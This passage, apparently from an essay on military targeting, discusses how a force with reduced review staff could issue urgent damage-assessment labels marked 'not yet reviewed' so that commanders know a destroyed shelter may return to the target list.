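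A force that has already cut its team to two, or used the saved hours to strike more targets, would struggle to supply those extra people. It could still send out urgent labels marked "not yet reviewed" and check them later the same day. A commander who reads "destroyed, not yet reviewed" knows that the shelter may return to the target list, and can keep a drone or satellite pass assigned to it until someone has checked the label.
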